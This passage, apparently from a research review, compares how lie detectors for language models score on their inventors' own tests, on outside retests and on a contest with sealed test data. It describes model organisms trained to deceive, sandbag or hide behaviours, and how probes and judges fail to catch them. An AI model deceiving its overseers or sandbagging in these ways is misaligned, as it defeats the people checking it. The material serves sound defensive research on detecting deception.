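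All three explanations predict a lower score on the other team's test, so the drop alone cannot show which is right. PINSPlus's drop came mainly from pre-processing, but that is also consistent with all three. Its team may have chosen the pre-processing steps that gave the best results. Nießl and colleagues may have failed to prepare the NEMO team's data as an expert would have. Or PINSPlus may need the full set of measurements and not be meant for data that has already been reduced.

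Further tests could help separate the explanations. If the PINSPlus team ran its method on the NEMO team's data and the results recovered, that would point to expertise as the explanation. Intended use is easier to judge if the inventors say in advance which data and goals their method is for. Otherwise they can dismiss any bad result as outside the method's intended use. Sauer describes a related problem, in which researchers discard unfavourable data and then redefine their question so that the remaining data seem representative.

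Sauer argues that showing partiality would require several neutral teams to take up the original question, each making its own reasonable choices, and the published result to be systematically more favourable than theirs. Each method in the experiment faced only one new design, which in the score model is a single new draw of the interaction. Nießl and colleagues therefore say their results do not show whether any of the four methods is good or bad in general.

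### CASP and the unpublished answer

One remedy is for outsiders to set the test and for inventors to run their own methods on it without knowing the answers. Structural biologists do this in CASP, the Critical Assessment of techniques for protein Structure Prediction. The review *Current and future directions in network biology* calls CASP the earliest formal initiative for assessing methods in computational biology.

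*Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* describes how, in the contest, a laboratory determines a protein's three-dimensional structure by X-ray crystallography but withholds it from publication while the competing teams try to predict it. *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods* explains that the assessors have the correct answer but the method developers do not. The developers therefore cannot tune their methods to the targets or drop the targets on which their methods do badly.

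CASP also deals with unequal expertise, because the people who know a method best choose its settings. Methods are less likely to be tested on tasks they weren't designed for, since teams know the task before they decide to enter. A poor result in CASP is therefore harder to excuse than one in the cross-design experiment.

DREAM, a series of contests modelled on CASP, asks teams to reconstruct the networks through which genes and proteins influence one another, using data from unpublished research. Its assessors do not know who submitted each prediction or what method they used. This protection against bias matters most when scoring involves judgement.

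A contest of this kind requires experimenters to delay publishing and keep supplying new cases, because a structure can't serve as a secret target once it is public. Somebody has to organise the contest and set the scoring rules before the predictions arrive, and inventors have to be willing to lose in public. *Toward better benchmarking* argues for such contests in cancer genomics but warns that establishing the correct answers may require additional experiments.

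Even then, the result shows how well a method works when experts use it. Nießl and colleagues think it may be more important to know how well it works for everyone else, since most users did not invent it. Sauer adds that contests tend to show more about what is achievable on a given task than about the properties of individual methods.

Alignment researchers would also need a supply of unpublished answers. Model organisms can provide one if the people who train them keep the training secret. But while a protein has the same structure whoever runs the contest, the organisers of an alignment contest would have to choose which behaviour to implant and how. Those choices could favour some methods over others.

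## Lie detectors retested by other groups

Since 2023, several groups have built lie detectors for language models and reported good results on their own tests. Other groups have retested some of these detectors on different models and kinds of lies. These retests are less tidy than the biologists' swap of study designs. A detector that works on one model's activations doesn't work on another's, so outsiders usually have to train a new copy. In the largest retest, the outsiders also entered a detector of their own.

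### How the four detectors work

The oldest of the four detectors needs only a model's answers. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues suspected that a model that has just lied will answer unrelated questions differently from an honest one. After a suspect statement, they asked the model 48 fixed yes/no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and reset the conversation after each. Some of the questions had no right answer, and one was in an invented language. A logistic regression (a formula that weighs the answers) then estimated the probability that the statement was a lie. They trained it on replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they had told either to lie or to be honest. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model got the same question right under an ordinary prompt.

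On this team's own tests, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 or more on new topics and on new instructions to lie. It reached 0.76 on 52 role-play scenarios that gave GPT-3.5 a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as playing a salesperson whose phone has a poor battery. The team also borrowed two ways of producing wrong answers from other researchers. The AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, when the model went along with a wrong answer the user had suggested, and 0.69 when the model had seen a run of examples whose answer was always "A". Using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", instead of its answers alone, raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.77.

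Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a detector in 2025 that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The detector is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to make the sum high for deceptive text and low for honest text. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe how to train such a probe. They pair factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, cut off the end of each statement, and use the activations from the last five remaining tokens (words or pieces of words). To score a reply, they average the probe's output over every token in the reply. Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

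Cooney and colleagues also introduced their own probe, Did-You-Lie. After the suspect message, they ask the model whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They trained it on conversations about which country a city is in, where the model had instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and stick to it. Earlier researchers had also applied probes to follow-up questions like this, but they had trained those probes on other text.

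The last detector is a second language model acting as a judge. Cooney and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the conversation, including any reasoning the tested model wrote before answering, but removed the system prompt, where any instruction to lie would appear. The judge rated its confidence that the tested model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as an alarm.

### Liars' Bench

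In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which collects lies and honest replies from four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. None of the researchers had worked on the unrelated-questions detector or on Apollo's probe. The lies vary both in what they are about and in the model's reason for telling them.

| Setting | Why the model lies | What counts as a lie |
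|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | It has instructions to deceive | A wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly |
| Convincing Game | It has instructions to convince the user of something about itself, such as being human | A claim that contradicts what it says about itself elsewhere |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Someone asks a multiple-choice question with a harmful purpose, such as making a bioweapon | A wrong choice where it earlier gave the right answer |
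| Gender Secret | Its training taught it to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | A denial, if its other answers show that it knows |
| Soft Trigger | Its training taught it to do badly when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | A wrong answer after such a phrase |

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describe several of these settings and use them to test new probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* treats the settings as different enough to show whether a probe works beyond its training data. However, not every model has data for every setting, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*. Of three settings used in that paper, Llama had data for all three, Gemma for only the Convincing Game, and Mistral and Qwen for only the two in which the user intends harm. Differences in results between models on this benchmark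 may therefore be due to the kinds of lies tested.

Cooney and colleagues report that both the older unrelated-questions detector and Apollo-style probes had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of the settings. The unrelated-questions detector's poor result was not a complete surprise, because its scores in its inventors' own tests had dropped when a model lied for a reason other than an instruction. Readers who saw only the headline scores in either detector's original paper would have expected much better.

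*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study from the same month, reached a similar conclusion with other models. The researchers built five settings from Claude models, including one in which the model answers maths questions badly unless a password is present. They did not let any method learn from labelled examples from these settings. Asking the model whether a transcript contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and linear probes did worse. The best method, training the model to be honest on unrelated data and then asking it, gave 0.88. The two studies are not fully independent, because Samuel Marks co-wrote both and they share the design of at least one setting.

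### The Institute's retest

Cooney and colleagues tested all four detectors on two kinds of lies. For the first, Varied Deception, they asked models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that lead to lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which left about 5,000 replies. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for Apollo's probe, 0.82 for Did-You-Lie and 0.81 for unrelated questions. The judge scored 0.95 or more on over half of the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning.

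For the second kind, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen to make 13 model organisms. One fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, another assumes the user is a woman, and a third does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The team then asked each model about its hidden behaviour, which it denies having. As controls, they asked about behaviours the models did not have. For example, they asked the model that assumes the user is a woman whether it knows the user's hair colour.

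| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

These are medians, and the judge's median on the trained lies was 0.82. The size of each drop is less certain than the final score, because the paper describes the starting figures as scores for prompted lies on the same base models, but its table of results by model gives different ones. For Did-You-Lie, the table gives 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models, which would make its drop larger.

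Did-You-Lie clearly had the best balanced accuracy of the three, but it only tied with Apollo's probe on AUROC. The gap in balanced accuracy between these two therefore comes from where their thresholds fell. The team had set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the resulting threshold for Apollo's probe worked badly on questions about hidden behaviour. If the scores of lies and honest replies were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold.

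So Apollo's probe still had some signal, but that is little help to someone auditing an unfamiliar model. Finding a better threshold requires labelled lies from that model, and an auditor who had those would have little need for the detector. Pacchiardi and colleagues had noted the same problem with their own method. One threshold would have worked for many of their experiments, but others needed a different one.

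### Why the scores fell

Some lie detectors fail on prompted lies as well as trained ones. Cooney and colleagues tested this by giving an ordinary Qwen model a written instruction to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it, the same behaviour they had trained into some of their model organisms. Apollo's probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both failed. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, and the judge scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

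The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did poorly on this behaviour because of the kind of lie involved. They had learned from false answers to factual questions or false statements of fact, which are quite unlike denying knowledge of a user's gender. In the score model's terms, they suited one benchmark but not the other. Fine-tuning does seem to be what hurt Did-You-Lie. The check covers only one of the three families of model organisms, so the explanation may differ for the other two.

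The Institute had a competing method, which gives some reason to distrust the poor scores it reported for the two older detectors. But it trained every detector separately for each model and searched over layers and classifier types for the probes. It also tried a newer training dataset for Apollo's probe, and activations instead of probabilities for the detector that asks unrelated questions. Neither change helped overall, so it reported the original versions. For its own probe, it chose among three wordings of the question, so all three detectors had some chance to benefit from selection.

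All this tuning used prompted lies, though. It may have improved detection on trivia questions while worsening it on the hidden behaviours, and the inventors might have tuned their detectors differently had they known about the second test. The retest is therefore better evidence of how well these detectors transfer from one kind of lie to another than of the best that each can do.

### The calibration error

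Cooney and colleagues rebuilt Apollo's probe and could match its published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores each token in a reply and averages these to score the whole reply. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be set so that 1% of ordinary replies score above it. Apollo's code instead set it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the replies.

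A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Of 1,000 ordinary replies, 980 have 100 low-scoring tokens each and 20 have a single high-scoring token. Those 20 tokens are about 0.02% of all the tokens, so the 99th percentile falls among the low scores. A threshold placed there flags all 20 short replies, or 2% of replies instead of the intended 1%. With other data, the same mistake could make the threshold too high, because single-token scores usually vary more than averages do.

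After the correction, the true positive rate on Apollo's role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was evidently too low and must have falsely flagged more than the intended 1% of ordinary replies. The correction does not affect the probe's AUROC.

Only the Institute's team has reported this error, and its appendix includes no response from Apollo's authors. But the evidence is fairly strong, because the team reproduced the published figure with the mistake and got a much lower one without it. The team also acknowledges that Apollo's authors had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

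A new set of questions would not have exposed this mistake, because anyone running the same code would have used the same threshold. Someone found it by rebuilding the method from its description and comparing the rebuilt version with the original code. This benefit of outside testing does not depend on the choice of benchmark.

Averaging over tokens is one of several defensible ways to score a reply. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, a 2025 study of Apollo's trained probes, compares eight monitoring methods. One averages the probe's scores over the whole reply, another takes the highest score, and a third asks the model whether it is deceptive and takes the probe's score at the word "No". Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both this study and the Apollo paper, so the retest is not fully independent.

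### Whether the models were lying

A retest can also give a wrong result because its labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues warned that a model trained to say something false may do so automatically, or may have come to believe it. In either case, a perfect lie detector would not flag the statement, and the benchmark would wrongly count a miss. The benchmark could also count a lie as caught when the detector had only picked up a side effect of the training.

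Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The builders of three families, including the sandbagging models and AuditBench, had checked only that the models behaved as intended. That check is reasonable for testing whether auditors can find hidden behaviour, but it does not show that the models are lying. Taylor and colleagues had written that their sandbagging models probably do not think of themselves as sandbagging.

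The best-supported open cases were the models that hide the user's gender. Their builders had shown that the assumed gender affects answers to questions that don't mention it. Cooney and colleagues tested this effect on less familiar tasks, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench model that should assume a man did so 49% of the time. The Institute's own models assumed the right gender in 60% of cases with one version of Qwen and 78% with the other. None of these models would be expected to reach 100%, since a model can often give a good answer without using what it believes about the user.

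The choice of base model adds to the doubt, because many earlier model organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which reports inaccurately on itself even without any special training. Asked 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, it falsely confessed to four things, such as having a hidden objective. On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, it confessed falsely 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two ordinary Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a model cannot report accurately on itself, a false denial from it may be a mistake rather than a lie.

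Labelling mistakes also matter. The Harm-Pressure Choice questions come from WMDP, a public set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked them with a model, which disagreed with the answer key in about 30% of cases. On the Llama replies in Liars' Bench, it disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score only about 0.77 on this data. The true effect is probably smaller, because the checking model also makes mistakes, and because a model that contradicts a wrong answer key is still lying if it believes the key. The team says it does not know how much these errors changed the published results.

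Smith and colleagues raise a different problem with an early version of the same setting, which the Liars' Bench team later toned down. In that version, the model was told that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and was asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues also told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, imitating the Convincing Game. Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that they think the prompt had changed what it believed.

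Bilal Chughtai, one of the critique's three authors, also co-wrote the Apollo paper. He has an interest in the question, because his own probe looks better if the outside benchmark is faulty. But Smith and colleagues criticize tests that Apollo used just as strongly. They doubt whether the model is deceiving anyone real in one of those tests, where it plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and then has to answer to its boss.

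These objections make the near-chance scores on Liars' Bench weaker evidence against the detectors, but they apply more to some settings than others. For example, a model that answers a question correctly, then gives a wrong answer when instructed to, is fairly clearly saying something it knows to be false.

### What the Institute's test favours

Cooney and colleagues wanted to be surer of their labels, so they trained their model organisms to write out the hidden belief in their reasoning and then deny it in the answer. For instance, the model that assumes the user is a woman writes in its reasoning that it knows this and should deny it, then tells the user it has no such information. The team discarded any conversation in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

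This gives the judge an advantage, because every lie left in the test comes with a written admission that the judge can read. The team acknowledges that this selection partly explains the judge's 0.82. The test excludes lies told without written reasons, which are the ones a judge would be most likely to miss. Wang and colleagues, who did not select their lies in this way, found that showing the reasoning to their classifier improved its AUROC only slightly. Their classifier was the model under test, not a stronger outside judge, so the two results are not directly comparable.

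Some such bias is hard to avoid when building a test. To label a statement as a lie, the builders must show what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues point out is already a form of lie detection. Any test with trustworthy labels will therefore consist of lies that at least one method can catch. The models' reasoning may also be unreliable as evidence, since the team trained them to write it. The team therefore added tasks like the French translation, where a belief should affect the answer without anyone asking about it.

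The results for the Institute's own probe, Did-You-Lie, are not what one would expect if the team had simply fitted the test to its method. On Varied Deception, the probe's median was slightly below that of Apollo's probe, even though half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up its lie if challenged, a situation included in Did-You-Lie's training. Did-You-Lie led on the trained models, where the questions invite a flat denial. It may be better at catching denials, or its training examples may resemble this test. Another group would have to choose the lies for a test to distinguish between these explanations.

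### Holding out whole types of lie

Developers sometimes discover for themselves that a lie detector fails to transfer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues built both their detectors and their test in a project linked to Anthropic's fellowship programme, and reported the failure in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* in August 2026. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings. In one, the model plays chess under the threat of deletion if its rating gets too high, and picks a worse move. In others, it falsely explains how it reached an answer, or abandons a correct answer to agree with the user.

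They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether a reply was a lie, using half of the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

If they had held out individual conversations instead of whole types, they would have reported an AUROC of 0.95, and every test item would still have been new to the detector. The table compares their result with those of the other detectors. BA stands for balanced accuracy.

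| Detector | Who built the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Pacchiardi and colleagues, its inventors | AUROC 0.99 or more on new topics, 0.76 on goal-directed lies |
| Unrelated questions | The Liars' Bench team | BA near chance in many settings |
| Unrelated questions | Cooney and colleagues | BA 0.85 on prompted lies, 0.50 on trained lies |
| Apollo's probe | Apollo Research, its inventors | At least 96% of lies caught; 73.2% on one data set after the correction |
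| Apollo's probe | The Liars' Bench team | BA near chance in many settings |
| Apollo's probe | Cooney and colleagues | BA 0.85 on prompted lies, 0.52 on trained lies |
| Did-You-Lie | Cooney and colleagues, its inventors | BA 0.81 on prompted lies, 0.65 on trained lies |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | Cooney and colleagues | BA 0.82 on trained lies, in a test that favours it |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Hopkins and colleagues, its inventors | AUROC 0.95 on types used in training, 0.70 to 0.75 on others |

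Whether a detector trained in one setting worked in another depended mostly on how much the two settings looked alike. Training on cases where a model falsely claims that it cannot make ASCII pictures helped detectors catch deliberate bad play at chess, where a model also pretends to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Combining more types of lie in training did not help either. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the detectors quickly learned the surface features of each setting.

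Hopkins and colleagues consider several reasons for this. A model may have no access to what caused its answer, so training cannot teach it to report the cause. Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes, or the pressure in the prompt may have changed what the model believed. The labels support the last two explanations. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each setting, it changed about a quarter of the labels. Where a model judged text presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Only one person checked GPT-5's labels, labelling ten or fewer examples of each type and agreeing with GPT-5 between 60% and 100% of the time.

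Holding out whole types of lie is a stricter test than holding out single items, but the builders still chose all 12 settings, and the same model labelled them. In the score model, each new type of lie has a partly new interaction with the method, but anything the settings share stays the same. For example, if GPT-5 tends to label a certain style of reply as a lie, a detector can learn that style from one half of the data and do well on the other half for the wrong reason. This kind of error would make transfer look better than it is, so it cannot explain a failure to transfer.

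The result also concerns only one way of building a detector. Larger models needed no fine-tuning to detect these lies. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 by answering questions about whether it, or another AI, had lied. Some of the settings were easy for a reader of the full conversation because the system prompt told the model to lie. The team did not try probes on these data, but it released the data, so other groups can.

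## Aletheia's Quest: a lie-detection contest with a hidden final test

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest. Cadenza Labs is a research group whose members co-wrote Liars' Bench. The National Deep Inference Fabric is a service at Northeastern University that gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open models. As in CASP, inventors ran their own methods while outsiders held the answers.

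### Who built the data

In March 2026 the organisers advertised for outside teams to build the test data. The advertisement, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), offered each chosen team $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, plus another $15,000 for data that met an agreed specification. The teams had to produce lies that would be hard for existing detectors to catch, and keep them private until the contest ended. Nine independent teams were building data sets, according to the contest's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026).

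Paying for lies that existing detectors miss biases the test against those detectors, much as an opponent's choice of benchmark does in the score model. The test should compare new detectors with each other more fairly, although it may favor one that works very differently from the existing ones.

Competitors submitted code, which ran without internet access on conversations the competitors had not seen. In the black-box track, a detector could read a conversation, question the suspect model further and use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models with between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles.

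A public leaderboard showed each detector's scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The final ranking depended on other data, which the organisers kept hidden until the end.

Much of the public detail about the contest comes from EleutherAI (2026), a retrospective that a competing non-profit research group published before the final ranking. Of the 30 teams that signed up, 19 submitted at least one detector. EleutherAI led both leaderboards for most of the month.

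### How published detectors did

EleutherAI lists the AUROC of six baseline detectors for each model family. The table shows each detector's average over the three families, along with the group's own final scores.

| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Model's own evaluation | Black-box | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
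| Probe averaged over the reply | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The judge nearly solved Iris but scored close to chance on Notus, where no baseline averaged above 0.57. A team that tested only on Iris could have concluded that a judge is enough to detect lies.

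Did-You-Lie, the probe that reads a model's answer when someone asks whether it lied, did well in its inventors' tests but poorly in the contest. Cooney and colleagues had found that it kept more signal on trained lies than the other detectors that use activations or output probabilities, but in the contest both of the other probes had a higher average. Its average was 0.565, with large differences between models. On Iris, it scored 0.854 for Qwen but 0.338 for Gemma, where it tended to rate honest replies as more suspicious than lies. The inventors didn't enter the probe themselves, so its poor result may partly come from how the organisers set it up.

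### EleutherAI's detector and the last-day overtaking

EleutherAI built its black-box detector around the judge that had done so badly on Notus. Instead of asking the judge for a verdict straight away, the detector takes it through several steps:

1. The judge sees the conversation with the suspect's final reply covered up, and answers the user's question from its own knowledge.
2. It rewrites the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without the hedging and filler.
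3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. The detector asks this twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

This raised the AUROC on Notus from 0.556 to 0.885 but added almost nothing on Iris. The white-box version also shows the suspect model its own conversation, as if it were auditing another model, and asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector gives this answer the same weight as the judge's. It uses a linear probe only when the conversation involves tools and the judge finds no factual claims to check.

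Two researchers, with coding agents doing much of the work, tried about 290 detector modules in roughly a month. Their balanced accuracy on the leaderboard rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 by the end of the second, after 26 submissions, and to 0.89 in the third.

EleutherAI's closest rival, SAIN, had stayed at an AUROC of 0.83 through the third week. On the final day, SAIN overtook EleutherAI in both tracks with a rapid series of small improvements, reaching about 0.97 with white-box access and 0.95 without. Its detector used a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting, and needed only one pass through the model. The leaderboard cannot show how much of SAIN's lead came from a better method and how much from fitting the validation sets.

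### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

Competitors did not know what was in Iris and Notus, but during the main phase they could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and see its score. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels. A team that uses the scores to decide what to submit next gradually fits its method to those labels without ever seeing them, which is called adaptive reuse of a held-out set. EleutherAI says it worked this way, and that most of its submissions were experiments whose results guided the next version.

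As an extreme example of how much can leak, suppose a validation set has 400 conversations, half of them lies, and the leaderboard reports plain accuracy. A team submits 101 detectors that guess at random but always give the same answer to the same conversation. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around 50%, so the best will score about 56%.

The team can do better by combining them. It reverses the answers of every detector that scored below 50%, so the 101 detectors now average about 52%. A majority vote among them is right on about 66% of the conversations, because their slight advantages add up while their errors partly cancel. With 401 detectors, the vote would be right on about 79%. On new conversations, either vote would still be right only half the time. At one submission every half hour, submitting the 101 detectors would take just over two days.

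There is no sign that anyone in the contest did this. A team that tries sensible ideas leaks less, since part of every gain is real. But if it keeps changes because they raised the score, some of them will suit only these particular conversations.

Blum and Hardt analysed this attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning contests. If a team fixes *k* methods in advance and tests them on *n* items, the largest error in the methods' scores grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If the team instead chooses each method after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow as √(*k* / *n*), which is much larger when *k* is large.

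Their remedy is to show a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the team learns only that it has not improved enough. The error in the best score then grows at most as (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), so it rises much less with extra submissions. EleutherAI quotes one of its leaderboard scores as 0.9451, which is much more precise than the scores such a system would normally release.

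Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their system compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Adding noise this way comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. The held-out set stays reliable for a very large number of queries, as long as only a limited number come from overfitted methods.

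Neither remedy protects a small benchmark much. With 400 items and 101 submissions, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.3, ignoring constant factors, and an error that large would make a leaderboard useless. The bound describes the worst case, so the error might be smaller in practice, but there is no guarantee that it would be.

A sealed final set is simpler. If no team sees a score on it before submissions close, nobody can tune a method to it, however many detectors they tried elsewhere. Scores on the set still have sampling noise, so the winner of a large field will usually have been a little lucky. The set also works only once, because people can tune to it after the results come out.

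Sealing also protects against a more direct leak, in which test items end up in a model's training data. *Position* (2025), which argues for using contests to evaluate generative AI, recommends treating test data as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network.

### Results on the sealed data

The organisers have since published results on ten hidden data sets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) recomputed the averages of 30 published entries over eight of these sets because they could not obtain the fine-tuned models for the other two. The top entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868.

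| | Validation sets | Eight hidden sets |
|---|---|---|
| SAIN, white-box | about 0.97 | At most 0.868 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.945 | At most 0.868 |

Al Zami and colleagues do not name the team behind the top entry, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether SAIN kept its lead. The upper limits in the table hold if both teams' final detectors are among the 30. In that case, SAIN's score fell by about 0.10 or more, and EleutherAI's by nearly 0.08 or more. Even picking the best white-box entry for each hidden set would give an average of only 0.90.

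Adaptive reuse may explain part of the fall, but the hidden sets also contain other kinds of lies. The hardest of the eight is named after Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their roles. No white-box entry scored above 0.610 on it, while the best white-box scores on the other seven ranged from 0.865 to 0.992. Running the final detectors on new conversations from the same sources as Iris and Notus would separate the two causes, because only adaptive reuse would lower those scores.

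Al Zami and colleagues also tested their own detectors, following a plan they had fixed before reading any test data. Their main detector adds two directions in a model's activations. One comes from having the model play honest and deceptive characters, and the other from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. The detector had averaged 0.906 on five Liars' Bench data sets for Llama 3.3 70B, but it averaged 0.657 on the contest's hidden data, which would have placed it 16th. The contest used different models as well as different lies, so the drop is not purely due to the new data sets.

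A linear probe, a much simpler detector, did better. The team had trained it in much the same way as Apollo's. It averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth of 30, although nobody had tuned it on the leaderboard.

That comparison may be unfair to the competitors. Most of the lying models consist of an ordinary model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues applied the adapters when they read the models' activations. But the organisers corrected their starter code on 22 July, and it is unclear whether the official white-box runs on the Qwen models applied the adapters. If not, the competitors' probes were reading activations from the ordinary model, which had never learned to lie.

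### How good a test it was

EleutherAI argues that Iris was too easy, which also makes its own result somewhat less impressive. In the second week, it submitted a detector with an AUROC of 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus, or 0.928 on average. Its final average was 0.945, an improvement of less than 0.02 over the rest of the contest. Submissions near the top of the leaderboard differed by a few thousandths, while the standard error of such an average is about 0.005 if each combination of model and data set has 400 conversations, half of them lies.

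The leaderboard ranked detectors by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then by AUROC, which the website had named before the contest began as the measure for the final ranking. The change made Iris look easier, because the judge's balanced accuracy there was only 0.821. Teams that had spent the three weeks adjusting their thresholds got no benefit from that work under AUROC. EleutherAI led before and after the change.

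In the first week, a team called yy scored a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track, higher than any white-box entry at the time. The organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. By then, the score had led EleutherAI, a leading team, to concentrate on black-box methods.

The lies themselves may be a more serious problem. The development data include claims such as "Panama City is the name of a country", which a judge can catch by checking facts, without learning anything about what the suspect believes. EleutherAI suspects that many of the validation lies were like this.

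The group also found that a judge can sometimes catch lies that contain no facts to check. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B got right five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time, and followed each with the same reply, in which the model denies knowing the answer. The denial is a lie only for the first 60. Three judge models reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly gave about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which works because models learn from much of the same text. This guessing would fail if fine-tuning had removed a fact from the model being judged, or if that model knew something the judge did not.

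This also makes it harder to tell how much access to a model's internals helps, which was the organisers' main question. EleutherAI and SAIN each gained only about 0.02 from white-box access. But EleutherAI's white-box detector was mostly its black-box detector with additions, and EleutherAI suspects that other strong entries were similar. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads the judge's activations rather than the suspect's. The small gain may mean that internals help little in detecting these lies, or that few teams found a good way to use them.

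### A wider battery of tests

When its validation score was no longer rising much, EleutherAI built its own test battery to prepare for the hidden data. The battery has 6,168 conversations from 28 sources, including Liars' Bench, the data from Cooney and colleagues, older public benchmarks and several sets the group made itself. It covers cases such as factual lies, denials of knowledge, secret-keeping, sandbagging and agents concealing what they have done.

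Twenty-eight sources give a much better idea of how a detector's score varies between benchmarks than two do. But EleutherAI chose the sources and used the battery to choose between its own detectors, so high scores on it are open to the same doubts as high scores on any self-built test. Low scores are harder to dismiss, and the group found some when it ran five of its linear probes on the battery after the contest. Each probe did very well on some of the data but scored significantly below chance on at least one set, rating honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

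## Finding hidden behaviours in models that another team trained

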